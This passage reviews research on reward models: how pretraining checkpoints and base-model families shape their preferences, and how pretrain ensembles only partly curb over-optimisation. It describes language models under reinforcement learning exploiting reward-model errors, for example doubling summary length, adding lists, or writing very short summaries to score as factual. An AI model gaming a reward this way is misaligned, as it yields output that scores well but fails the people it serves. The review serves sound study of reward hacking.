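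The pretraining seed also affected agreement when the whole network was fine-tuned. On held-out MNLI pairs, two models from the same checkpoint gave the same label 93.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for two models from different checkpoints. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. Sharing a checkpoint thus added 3.5 points of agreement on familiar data and 6.4 points on unfamiliar data. Even models from different checkpoints agreed on these HANS pairs much more often than the 50% expected from random guesses between the two labels.

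### Five checkpoints with five fine-tuning runs each

Eisenstein and colleagues applied this design to reward models. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). All the runs were trained to fill in missing stretches of text from C4, a large collection of web pages. No run covered the whole corpus, so each checkpoint had seen a different sample of it. They then fine-tuned every checkpoint five times on each of three tasks, which gave 225 reward models.

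For the summary task, the reward models learned from human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. For the dialogue task, they learned from preferences between an assistant's possible replies. For the factuality task, they instead learned from examples labelled for whether one text follows from another, and then judged whether a summary followed from a news article.

Accuracy on held-out data rose with model size, from 65.8% to 71.4% for summaries, from 66.7% to 69.2% for dialogue and from 86.7% to 91.3% for factuality. Across the 25 reward models of each size, the standard deviation was between 0.3 and 0.8 points for summaries and dialogue and at most 1.2 points for factuality, so the choice of checkpoint hardly affected held-out accuracy.

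Crossing pretraining seeds with fine-tuning seeds makes it possible to divide the common error c, the part that fine-tuning seeds cannot change. For checkpoint k, let c = g + pₖ, where g is the average over all pretraining seeds and pₖ is peculiar to that checkpoint. The error of fine-tuning run j is then

eⱼₖ = g + pₖ + uⱼₖ

A finetune ensemble of five has an error variance of Var(p) + Var(u)/5 around g, while a pretrain ensemble of five has (Var(p) + Var(u))/5. If p and u each have a standard deviation of one point, the standard deviation of the error around g is 1.41 points for a single reward model, 1.10 for the finetune ensemble and 0.63 for the pretrain ensemble. Neither ensemble reduces g, which includes any mistake that the corpus, the architecture or the preference data cause in every run.

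### Selection exploits errors peculiar to the checkpoint

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how the reward models behave under optimisation by using them for best-of-n selection, with up to 64 candidate summaries or 32 candidate replies. They measured how often two reward models gave the same candidate the highest score. They also scored the selected candidate with other reward models, some fine-tuned from the same checkpoint as the model used to select it and some from different checkpoints.

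The table gives the results for the largest number of candidates. Two models that chose at random would agree on 1.6% of the summaries and 3.1% of the replies.

| Task and model size | Same choice, same checkpoint | Same choice, different checkpoints | Score from the model that chose | Score from the same checkpoint | Score from different checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 58.9% | 30.3% | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
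| Summaries, 770M | 54.6% | 26.0% | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Summaries, 3B | 43.3% | 26.2% | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Dialogue, 220M | 54.8% | 31.8% | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| Dialogue, 770M | 50.6% | 32.4% | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| Dialogue, 3B | 46.6% | 34.5% | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

Reward models that shared a checkpoint agreed more often and gave higher scores to each other's choices. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared checkpoint keeps the members of an ensemble too similar. But the checkpoint does not fully determine which summary a model chooses. Even among the smallest reward models, two from the same checkpoint chose different summaries in about 41% of cases.

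For the 3-billion-parameter summary models, the model that picked the chosen summary gave it 2.88, while models from other checkpoints gave it 2.35, revealing an overestimate of 0.53 points. Models from the same checkpoint gave it 2.63, so they detected 0.25 points of that overestimate, the part due to u. They missed the remaining 0.28 points because they shared the part due to p. No model in the comparison could detect the part due to g.

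The undetected part grows as selection gets stronger. With two candidate summaries, reward models from the same checkpoint scored the chosen one 0.09 points higher than models from other checkpoints did. With 64 candidates, the gap was 0.28 points. Developers sometimes train a language model against one reward model and check the result with another. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that did this with two reward models trained on separate halves of the preference data. Both reward models shared the same pretraining data, so the check may have understated how much the language model exploited the first one.

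### Larger checkpoints leave more to the fine-tuning seed

The gap in agreement is smaller at the largest model size, but it does not disappear, as Eisenstein and colleagues emphasise. On summaries, sharing a checkpoint raised agreement by 28.6 points for the 220-million-parameter models and by 17.1 points for the 3-billion-parameter ones. On dialogue, it raised agreement by 23.0 and 12.1 points respectively.

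Between the smallest and largest sizes, the share of the overestimate that a model from the same checkpoint misses also fell, from 73% to 53% on summaries and from 64% to 41% on dialogue.

The fine-tuning seed appears to have more influence on larger reward models. As reward models grew, agreement between those from the same checkpoint fell by 15.6 points on summaries and 8.2 points on dialogue. Agreement between those from different checkpoints changed less, rising from 31.8% to 34.5% on dialogue and falling from 30.3% to 26.2% on summaries. If larger checkpoints were more alike, this agreement should have risen on both tasks.

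The reason for this trend is unclear. A larger checkpoint might offer more features that fit the preference data about equally well. The training recipe could also be responsible, since the researchers used the same learning rate for all three sizes on these tasks, and a given rate can change a larger network's outputs more. The trend is based on only three sizes and may not continue to the much larger reward models that developers now use.

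### How much a pretrain ensemble helps

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared single reward models with finetune and pretrain ensembles. They used T5-XXL, a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same preference data, as the judge. It was 79.5% accurate on held-out summaries, about eight points above the best of the smaller models. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the judge scored the selected answer above an ordinary answer from the same language model. The table gives win rates for ensembles that averaged their members' scores, again with 64 summaries or 32 replies to choose from.

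| Task and model size | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretrain ensemble did best in every row. Its lead over the finetune ensemble was 2.1 to 3.6 points on summaries and 1.1 to 1.6 points on dialogue, with no steady trend across model sizes. On summaries, more than half of its advantage over a single reward model came from varying the checkpoint. On dialogue at the largest size, the finetune ensemble alone provided 2.6 points of that 3.7-point advantage. The method of combining scores mattered less, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

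These gains are small compared with the effect of model size. On summaries, a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter reward model.

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may make the same mistakes and overstate the win rates. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. They prompted it to choose the better of two answers. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single reward models. The pretrain ensemble was significantly better than the finetune ensemble on summaries (p < 0.001), but the difference on dialogue was not significant.

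The next table shows the T5-XXL judge's average score after reinforcement learning with a weak penalty on the KL divergence (λ = 0.01 for summaries and 0.025 for dialogue). The ensembles again averaged their members' rewards.

| Task and model size | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| Summaries, 770M | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
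| Summaries, 3B | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Dialogue, 220M | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Dialogue, 770M | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| Dialogue, 3B | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |

Here the advantage of different checkpoints does shrink as the reward models get larger. On dialogue, the pretrain ensemble led the finetune ensemble by 1.18 points with the smallest reward models and by 0.08 with the largest. On summaries, the lead fell from 0.49 points to 0.01, although it was still 0.23 points at the largest size when the ensembles used the median instead of the mean. These comparisons hold the penalty fixed, but the trained language models may still have moved different distances from the original. When Eisenstein and colleagues plotted the judge's score against the KL divergence, the pretrain ensembles consistently did better.

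Pretrain ensembles could still be over-optimised. With the smallest reward models on summaries, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score from −0.34 to −0.82 for a pretrain ensemble and from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single reward model. By T5-XXL's scores, pretrain ensembles had this problem only at the smallest size. PaLM 2's scores showed more over-optimisation, which suggests that T5-XXL made some of the same mistakes as the reward models. Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles in a study at about the same time, but their preference labels came from a model rather than from people.

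### Failures that every checkpoint shared

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for mistakes that the pretrain ensembles had failed to prevent. They trained language models against each member of an ensemble and against the whole ensemble. Each reward model had 770 million parameters, and the ensemble's reward was the mean of its members' scores. They inspected the outputs and found five properties that had changed dramatically.

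| Task | Change during reinforcement learning | What the preference data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | About 50% of replies contain a list | About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contain one |
| Summaries | Length doubles | Preferred summaries are slightly longer |
| Summaries | The longest passage copied from the post doubles | Preferred summaries copy slightly more |
| Factuality | Summaries become much shorter | No preference data |
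| Factuality | Fewer summaries contain numbers | No preference data |

The size of these changes is the main evidence that something went wrong. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and both were much shorter than the summaries the language model wrote after training. The reward models had apparently learned to score longer summaries higher, even at lengths far beyond those in their training pairs.

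Some of the five failures varied more between ensemble members than others. The share of replies with lists rose to about 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble, so the pretraining seed had some influence on this preference. Because the ensemble averaged the members' scores, a strong preference in three of them could outweigh the other two. On the factuality task, however, every member made summaries quickly become shorter and include fewer numbers.

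That may be why pretrain ensembles gained so little on factuality. Both kinds of ensemble did only slightly better than single reward models, and they differed little from each other. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that all the reward models allow the same simple strategy of writing very little. A short summary makes few claims, so it has few chances to contradict the article. A reward model that gives it a high score may be measuring factuality correctly. The mistake is then to reward only factuality, which a different choice of checkpoint would not correct.

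The agreement could also come from the language models being trained, which all started from the same weights for each task and may have learned some kinds of output more easily than others. If a language model can easily turn any reply into a list, training it with different reward models will lead to lists each time, even if those reward models only mildly favour lists or favour something that usually comes with them. Scoring pairs of replies that differ only in format would test more directly whether the reward models share the preference.

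Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared failures to the distance between the outputs and the training data. Earlier work had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can push a language model's outputs into regions where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong way. The researchers suggest explicitly measuring how far an answer is from the preference data, because methods that ignore this distance may fail in the same way as ensembles.

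The worked example with length and quality shows how reward models from different checkpoints can disagree nearby and agree far away. With heads that start at zero, a unit of length adds 0.8 to the score on the first checkpoint and a unit of quality adds 0.2, while on the second these numbers are reversed. Suppose an answer is one unit worse than its rival and k units longer. The two margins are

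first checkpoint: 0.8k − 0.2

second checkpoint: 0.2k − 0.8

When k is 1, the margins are 0.6 and −0.6, so the reward models disagree and their average is zero. When k is 10, the margins are 7.8 and 1.2. Both models prefer the worse answer, so an ensemble that takes the lower margin does too. Changing the checkpoint changed the weight on length but left it positive, because longer answers were better in every training pair. A pretrain ensemble therefore corrects the mistake for small differences in length but not for large ones, and reinforcement learning can produce large ones.

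In the example, the reward models extrapolate in the same direction because both checkpoints represent length and the training pairs reward it. Distance from the data alone does not explain the shared direction. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the members of an ensemble with different seeds, or even different models, may still make the same errors once optimisation has pushed outputs far from the data.

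### How different the checkpoints are

Changing only the pretraining seed may not make checkpoints very different. The five T5 runs at each size used the same architecture, objective, corpus and preference data. If pretraining on C4 always makes length easy to extract, it will do so whatever the seed. Studies of repeated pretraining give some idea of how much the seed affects a model.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained ten seeds of a language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used MDL probes to measure how efficiently each model represented seven properties of text, including parts of speech, topic and sentiment. The results were similar across seeds throughout training. Since MDL is also the measure that predicted which features fine-tuned models rely on, this suggests that seeds agree on how extractable such features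 are. None of the seven properties was length, format or copying, however, and two seeds can represent a feature equally well in combination with different other features.

The models' answers were less alike than their representations. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, that would mean two models gave the same answer 62.5% of the time.

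Agreement between seeds was highest early in training, when kappa was about 0.7 and the models were much worse. The researchers suspect that the models all gave the same wrong default answers at this stage.

Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A pretraining seed can therefore occasionally make a large difference, although a developer would probably notice and discard such a run. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but they attribute these to unreliable tests. The BERT results may have the same problem, since they rest on only 60 occupations.

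Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds from the same collection to measure how similar the models' predictions were during training. For each position in a text, they calculated the KL divergence between two seeds' predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word), then averaged over 4,662 tokens. Similarity changed in four phases:

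- Until about step 16, all the models predict every token with nearly equal probability, so they differ little.
- From step 16 to step 256, they learn how common each token is and quickly become more alike.
- From step 256 to about step 2,000, they begin to use context and quickly become less alike, even though all of them are getting better at prediction.
- After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest stay about as different as they were at the start.

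Larger models reconverged faster. If this trend holds for T5, checkpoints with 3 billion parameters should be more alike than those with 220 million, and different seeds of the much larger models used today might be very similar. A pretrain ensemble would then offer less protection as models grow. That would fit its shrinking lead in reinforcement learning, but not the agreement figures for summaries, where reward models from different checkpoints agreed less at larger sizes. Predicting the next token is also a different task from scoring answers, and two models can make the same predictions using different features.

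Fehlauer and colleagues tested this trend only in models with up to 410 million parameters. The seeds they chose appear to include one of the two unstable runs at that size, which would make the largest models look less alike than normal. The researchers also found the same sharp divergence and slow reconvergence in the BERT checkpoints from Sellam and colleagues, so the pattern is not specific to one family of models.

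Seeds converged most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They remained further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended training less alike than they began. This may help explain which mistakes the T5 reward models shared. Length, lists and copied passages are simple properties of text that would appear millions of times in every pretraining run. Judging whether a reply about an obscure subject is correct depends on rare content, where checkpoints differ more. Reward models from different seeds might therefore favor the same simple properties but score correctness differently, though nobody appears to have tested this directly.

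Other work on small models shows that much of their internal organisation recurs across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the attention heads of a small language model respond to different patterns of tokens. The large-scale structure was very similar across four seeds, and most of the differences appeared later in training.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a mistake that recurs across pretraining runs without preference data. At one stage of training, small language models do worse than chance on a test in which a name appears twice in a sentence, apparently because they tend to copy the repeated name. All nine runs with 160 million parameters did this. Three varied the overall seed, three only the order of the data and three only the initial weights. At the lowest point, accuracy averaged 27.7% and ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. Replacing the second occurrence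 of the name with a different name shifted every run towards the right answer, so the mistake probably has the same cause in all of them.

The dip is temporary, and it concerns predicting text rather than judging it. But it shows that a failure common to many pretraining seeds can arise without fine-tuning data, since these models were not fine-tuned. The shared preferences for length and lists could likewise come from the corpus, the architecture or the objective. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their T5 checkpoints, so researchers could use MDL probes to test whether length, lists and copied text are equally easy to extract from each one.

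## Reward models built on different base model families

The T5 checkpoints of each size differed only in pretraining seed, and reward models built on them still shared several failures. Developers usually choose between base models that differ much more. Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen differ in training text, architecture and post-training methods. If the checkpoint influences what a reward model rewards, reward models built on these families should differ clearly, but it will be harder to tell which of the many differences between the families is responsible.

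### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten released reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji. This exhaustive search finds each model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without requiring a guess beforehand about what the model favours.

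Two of the reward models came from the same developer. The one built on Gemma 2 2B gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama 3.2 3B gave its highest score to "freedom". The Gemma-based model scored slurs and words for violence lowest, while most of the Llama-based model's lowest scores went to fragments of computer code.

To compare whole rankings, the researchers calculated Kendall's τ for every pair of reward models. It is 1 if two rankings put every pair of tokens in the same order and 0 if they agree only as often as chance. They then tested how well a shared base model predicted a high τ. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to this work, reports an R² of 0.27, meaning that factor alone accounted for about 27% of the variance in τ.

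That figure includes the effects of anything correlated with the base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked second, third and fifth on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, while the Llama-based models had 3 or 8 billion parameters and ranked between 10th and 20th. When Christian, Kirk and colleagues put base model, developer, size and benchmark rank into one regression, benchmark rank accounted for nearly all of the effect. In the best-fitting regression, its coefficient was 0.69 and the base model's was 0.05. The base model's separate effect was not significant at the 5% level in the full regression, so the ten released models provide only weak evidence that the base model itself affects the whole ranking.

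### Words for agency and communion

The follow-up concerned a narrower difference, suggested by the words "love" and "freedom". Psychologists distinguish agency, which concerns individual goals, from communion, which concerns relationships with other people. Christian, Thompson and colleagues took words for each from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated, including "success" and "skills" for agency and "friends" and "relationships" for communion.

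They also wrote 54 prompts. The 27 positive ones combine three adjectives ("best", "greatest" and "most good"), three endings ("ever", "in the world" and "of all time") and three ways of asking for a single word. The 27 negative ones ask for the worst thing in the same ways. For each prompt and each of the same ten reward models, the researchers found the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

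On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative prompts, both differences reversed. This reversal rules out the explanation that each family gives certain words high scores whatever the prompt.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart and the two families overlapped a great deal. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a random result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, averaging 3.67 and 2.33.

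A second dictionary covers five moral concerns. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care showed the expected reversal on negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. Those results may reflect how each family scores the words in general, so they are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

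### The same difference before reward training

If the reward models inherited this difference, their base models should already show it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same prompts and measured the probability each model assigned to 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. On positive prompts, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed on negative prompts. These differences appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

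They also wanted to search the whole vocabulary for differences between two language models, as they had done with reward scores. For this they used a mathematical connection between language models and rewards. For a prompt x, the penalised objective that reinforcement learning maximises is

average r(x, y) − λ · KL(π, π₁)

where π₁ is the original language model and π is the new one. Define a third model by multiplying each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

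π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + λ · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives λ · log Z(x) − λ · KL(π, π₂). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π and π₂ are identical, so π₂ is the best possible result of training π₁ on the reward r.

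The same equation can be used in reverse to find the reward that would turn any language model into another, as long as both give some probability to the same answers. Up to scale and a constant for each prompt, this implicit reward is the logarithm of the second model's probability for an answer divided by the first's. It exists even if nobody trained one model from the other.

The raw ratio is a poor guide to what the models would actually write, however. Suppose one model gives a meaningless fragment a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other gives it 10⁻⁹. The log ratio is 6.9. If a sensible word rises from 10% to 50%, the log ratio is only 1.6, so the fragment ranks higher although neither model would ever produce it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

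score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p and q are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. The sensible word now scores 0.48 and the fragment about 0.000000003. With this weighting, the score is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other. It ranks the tokens whose probabilities differ enough to matter.

To check the measure, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer positive prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then tried to recover those words by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. Several of the eight measures they tested ranked all ten words in the top ten when the prompt format matched the one used in training. When the format didn't match, the weighted score tied with one other measure for the best result, and they chose it because swapping the two models changes only its sign.

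In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 shared tokens, meaning that Llama favoured it most. "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), and the gap usually grew with model size.

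The gap may grow partly because larger models put more of their probability on their top answer. When Gemma puts nearly all its probability on "Love", every other word gets less, so the log ratio for "Freedom" rises even if the order of Gemma's answers stays the same. The direction of the difference is therefore more informative here than its size.

### Reward models trained on identical data

The released reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data and settings for both: the Bradley-Terry loss, two passes through the data, batches of 16 pairs and LoRA. They used two preference datasets: Skywork, which had about 77,000 pairs, and Unified Feedback, from which they took subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. They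 saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the exhaustive token search on each copy.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest in the first saved copies. Training on the same preference data narrowed the gap over the first four copies but did not close it, and it levelled off about a third of the way through training. Between the first copy and the last, the Gemma-based model raised the rank of agency words such as "choice" and lowered that of communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model did the opposite, raising "families" and "marriages" and lowering "accuracy" and "decision".

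It is unclear how the difference gets into a reward model, because a new random head should have no consistent preference for "love" or "freedom". The first saved copy had already trained on about 16,000 preference pairs, so its head had presumably learned to reward features that go with a good answer. Those features may raise the scores of different words in the two networks. This would be the same process as in the fixed-feature model, but Christian, Thompson and colleagues did not examine the features and say that finding the mechanism will require other tools.

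The final gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models depended on the amount of preference data but little on its source. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. That estimate depends mainly on the largest subset, and the researchers fixed the random seeds and report no repeat runs. Another seed could make the final gap in any one run somewhat larger or smaller, and could change the amount of data needed to close it. The seed is unlikely to explain the direction of the difference, which also appears in the released models and the base models.

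More pairs also meant more training steps. Two passes through 13,000 pairs take about 1,600 steps, compared with about 13,000 steps for 106,000 pairs, so either new information or longer training could have reduced the gap. The Skywork runs suggest that longer training alone is not enough, because their gap stopped narrowing after about 51,000 pairs and remained for thousands of steps. Training on the small subsets for as many steps as the large one would separate the two explanations.

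In an exploratory experiment, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based model did. During training on the Skywork data, its gap from the Llama-based model did not narrow and may have widened. The gap remained with the largest subset of Unified Feedback. The figure of 100,000 pairs therefore applies to one difference between two base models, and other differences may need much more data to disappear.

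Two released reward models built on Gemma and Llama still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues (2024) trained them with a method that keeps the original language output layer and adds a penalty to preserve the network's ability to generate text. This probably keeps the features closer to those of the checkpoint, which would help the inherited difference persist. Christian, Thompson and colleagues also suggest this explanation, but nobody has tested it by training the same models on the same data without the penalty.

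LoRA and the low learning rate in the matched runs may have had a similar effect. The influence of pretraining disappears in some fine-tuning regimes, so a developer who trains the whole network with a higher learning rate might close the gap with fewer pairs.

### What the base models do not have in common

The matched runs show that the choice of checkpoint can change a reward model's scores even when the preference data stay the same. They don't show which property of the checkpoint causes the change. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B differ in size, architecture, vocabulary and pretraining text, and any of these could affect which features are easy for a reward model to use. A different random seed alone can also change a checkpoint, but the results agree across model sizes and minor versions, so the seed is unlikely to be the cause here.

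Instruction tuning is a more serious complication. Both reward models started from checkpoints that Meta and Google had already trained to behave as assistants, using their own data and judgements of what a good answer is. Part of what the reward models inherited may therefore come from earlier preference training. The follow-up's title attributes the bias to pretraining, and the evidence is that the versions without instruction tuning show the same difference in their word probabilities. A stronger test would train reward models directly from those versions. If the gap were just as large, instruction tuning could not be its main cause.

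### Swapping the fine-tuning data

The matched runs don't show how large the effect of the base model is compared with the effect of the data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied both, although they used language models instead of reward models. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the instruction datasets that the models' developers had used, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds for each combination.

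They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. For each bias, they compared answers to a neutral prompt with answers to a prompt designed to trigger it. This gave each fine-tuned model 32 scores between −1 and 1. The researchers then examined whether the scores were more alike for models that shared a base or for models that shared a dataset.

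The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. It is near 1 if models are much closer to their own group than to the other, and near 0 if the groups overlap. The second column and the distances use the 32 scores, while the third column uses about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette, 32 scores | Silhouette, scenarios | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
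|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

Grouping by base model fit best in both cases, but all the silhouette scores were low. Models that shared a base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, and those that shared an instruction dataset were about 4% closer. On the scenario scores, grouping by instruction data was also statistically significant, so the data had some influence of their own.

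The most useful result on shared failures concerns belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one of the two measures, the base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their developers' original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo models still scored below zero and most T5 models above it. The checkpoint, rather than the datasets, had apparently determined the direction of a bias that was barely measurable before fine-tuning. A developer who tests a base model for a bias and finds none may therefore still get a reward model that has it.

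Fine-tuning seeds also mattered. When Itzhak and colleagues retrained each base model on its original dataset and averaged the scores over three seeds, the correlation with the developer's own version was only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Some of the mismatch may be because they used LoRA and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. LoRA is unlikely to explain the main result, because they found the same grouping by base model in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fully fine-tuned on two shared datasets. But OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so comparing them doesn't show that pretraining text caused the difference.

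In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained eight language models, one for each combination of two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The base models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The UltraFeedback dataset emphasises following instructions and being truthful, while HH-RLHF puts more weight on harmlessness.

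The test was a choice between honesty and kindness. In one scenario, someone has baked a bad cake and asks an expert how it tastes. The language model sees the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses what the expert would say from eight options, including polite evasions such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted a model from psychology in which a speaker chooses each remark u about a true state s with a probability proportional to

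exp( α [ ω_inf · U_inf(u, s) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u, φ) ] )

The three terms in brackets measure how informative the remark is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the impression the speaker wants to give. That impression, φ, ranges from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). The weights ω show how much each aim counts, and α shows how consistently the speaker picks the best remark.

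The estimates changed most in the first quarter of training. With both datasets and both methods, Qwen gave more weight to being informative, and Llama gave more to the impression it made. The datasets had the expected effects, with UltraFeedback raising the weight on information for both base models. But the two base models still differed after training, much as the matched reward models did.

The one exception was PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with which φ ended near 0.7 for both base models and both datasets. With DPO, which trains directly on the preference pairs, φ rose almost to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which may explain why they ended at similar values. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 and is one of the ten reward models that Christian, Kirk and colleagues searched. A language model can therefore acquire preferences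 from two checkpoints, its own and that of the reward model used to train it.

Neither experiment trained reward models. A fine-tuned language model keeps its original output layer, so it should be more likely to keep its original preferences than a model with a new random head. A comparable experiment on reward models would train one on every combination of several base models, preference datasets and seeds. The matched runs covered different base models and datasets, but they didn't repeat each combination with different seeds, so we can't tell how much of the variation between runs was random.

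### From different values to shared errors

"Love" and "freedom" are both acceptable answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. If people generally prefer one of them, at least one family of reward models misrepresents that preference, but comparing the families doesn't show which one, and it can't reveal a mistake that both make. Both tasks require comparing the reward scores with an outside standard.

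Christian, Kirk and colleagues compared the rankings of the ten reward models with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. They collected 1.8 million of these choices, covering about 7,500 items. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Two reward models would therefore put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a reward model would agree with the human ranking about 65% of the time.

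The reward models thus share many departures from the human ranking, some of them across both base families. People ranked "universe" first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. The most troubling case was "Black people", which ranked about 200th among human respondents and about 6,600th among the reward models. References to minority groups also scored very low in the search over single tokens, in both Gemma-based and Llama-based models. The researchers suspect that these terms appear more often in rejected answers, so reward models learn to penalise the terms themselves.

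Some differences from this human ranking are not errors, because visitors to the website were not a representative sample, they saw pictures of the items, and some items had only a handful of comparisons. These limitations lower the reward models' agreement with the human ranking but not with each other. However, they seem unlikely to move one item by more than 6,000 places in the average of ten models.

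Reward models in both families also tended to give higher scores to words that are more frequent in English, which looks more like a product of pretraining. For the prompt about the best thing, this effect was statistically significant in all ten models. Frequent words also tend to be more positive, and after the researchers controlled for that, the effect remained significant in only two. For the worst thing, it was significant in eight. Pretraining teaches a network to give common words a high probability, and some of this may carry over into reward scores. If so, switching from Llama to Gemma would not fix the mistake, because all language models learn which words are common.

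All these results come from very short answers, which are unlike the replies in preference data. After training on Skywork, the Qwen-based reward model gave its highest score to "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word that appears in capitals in software licences. Christian, Kirk and colleagues also searched for longer answers by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise or lower the score. The results resembled those for single tokens, but many of the longer answers were ungrammatical strings that no language model would normally write.

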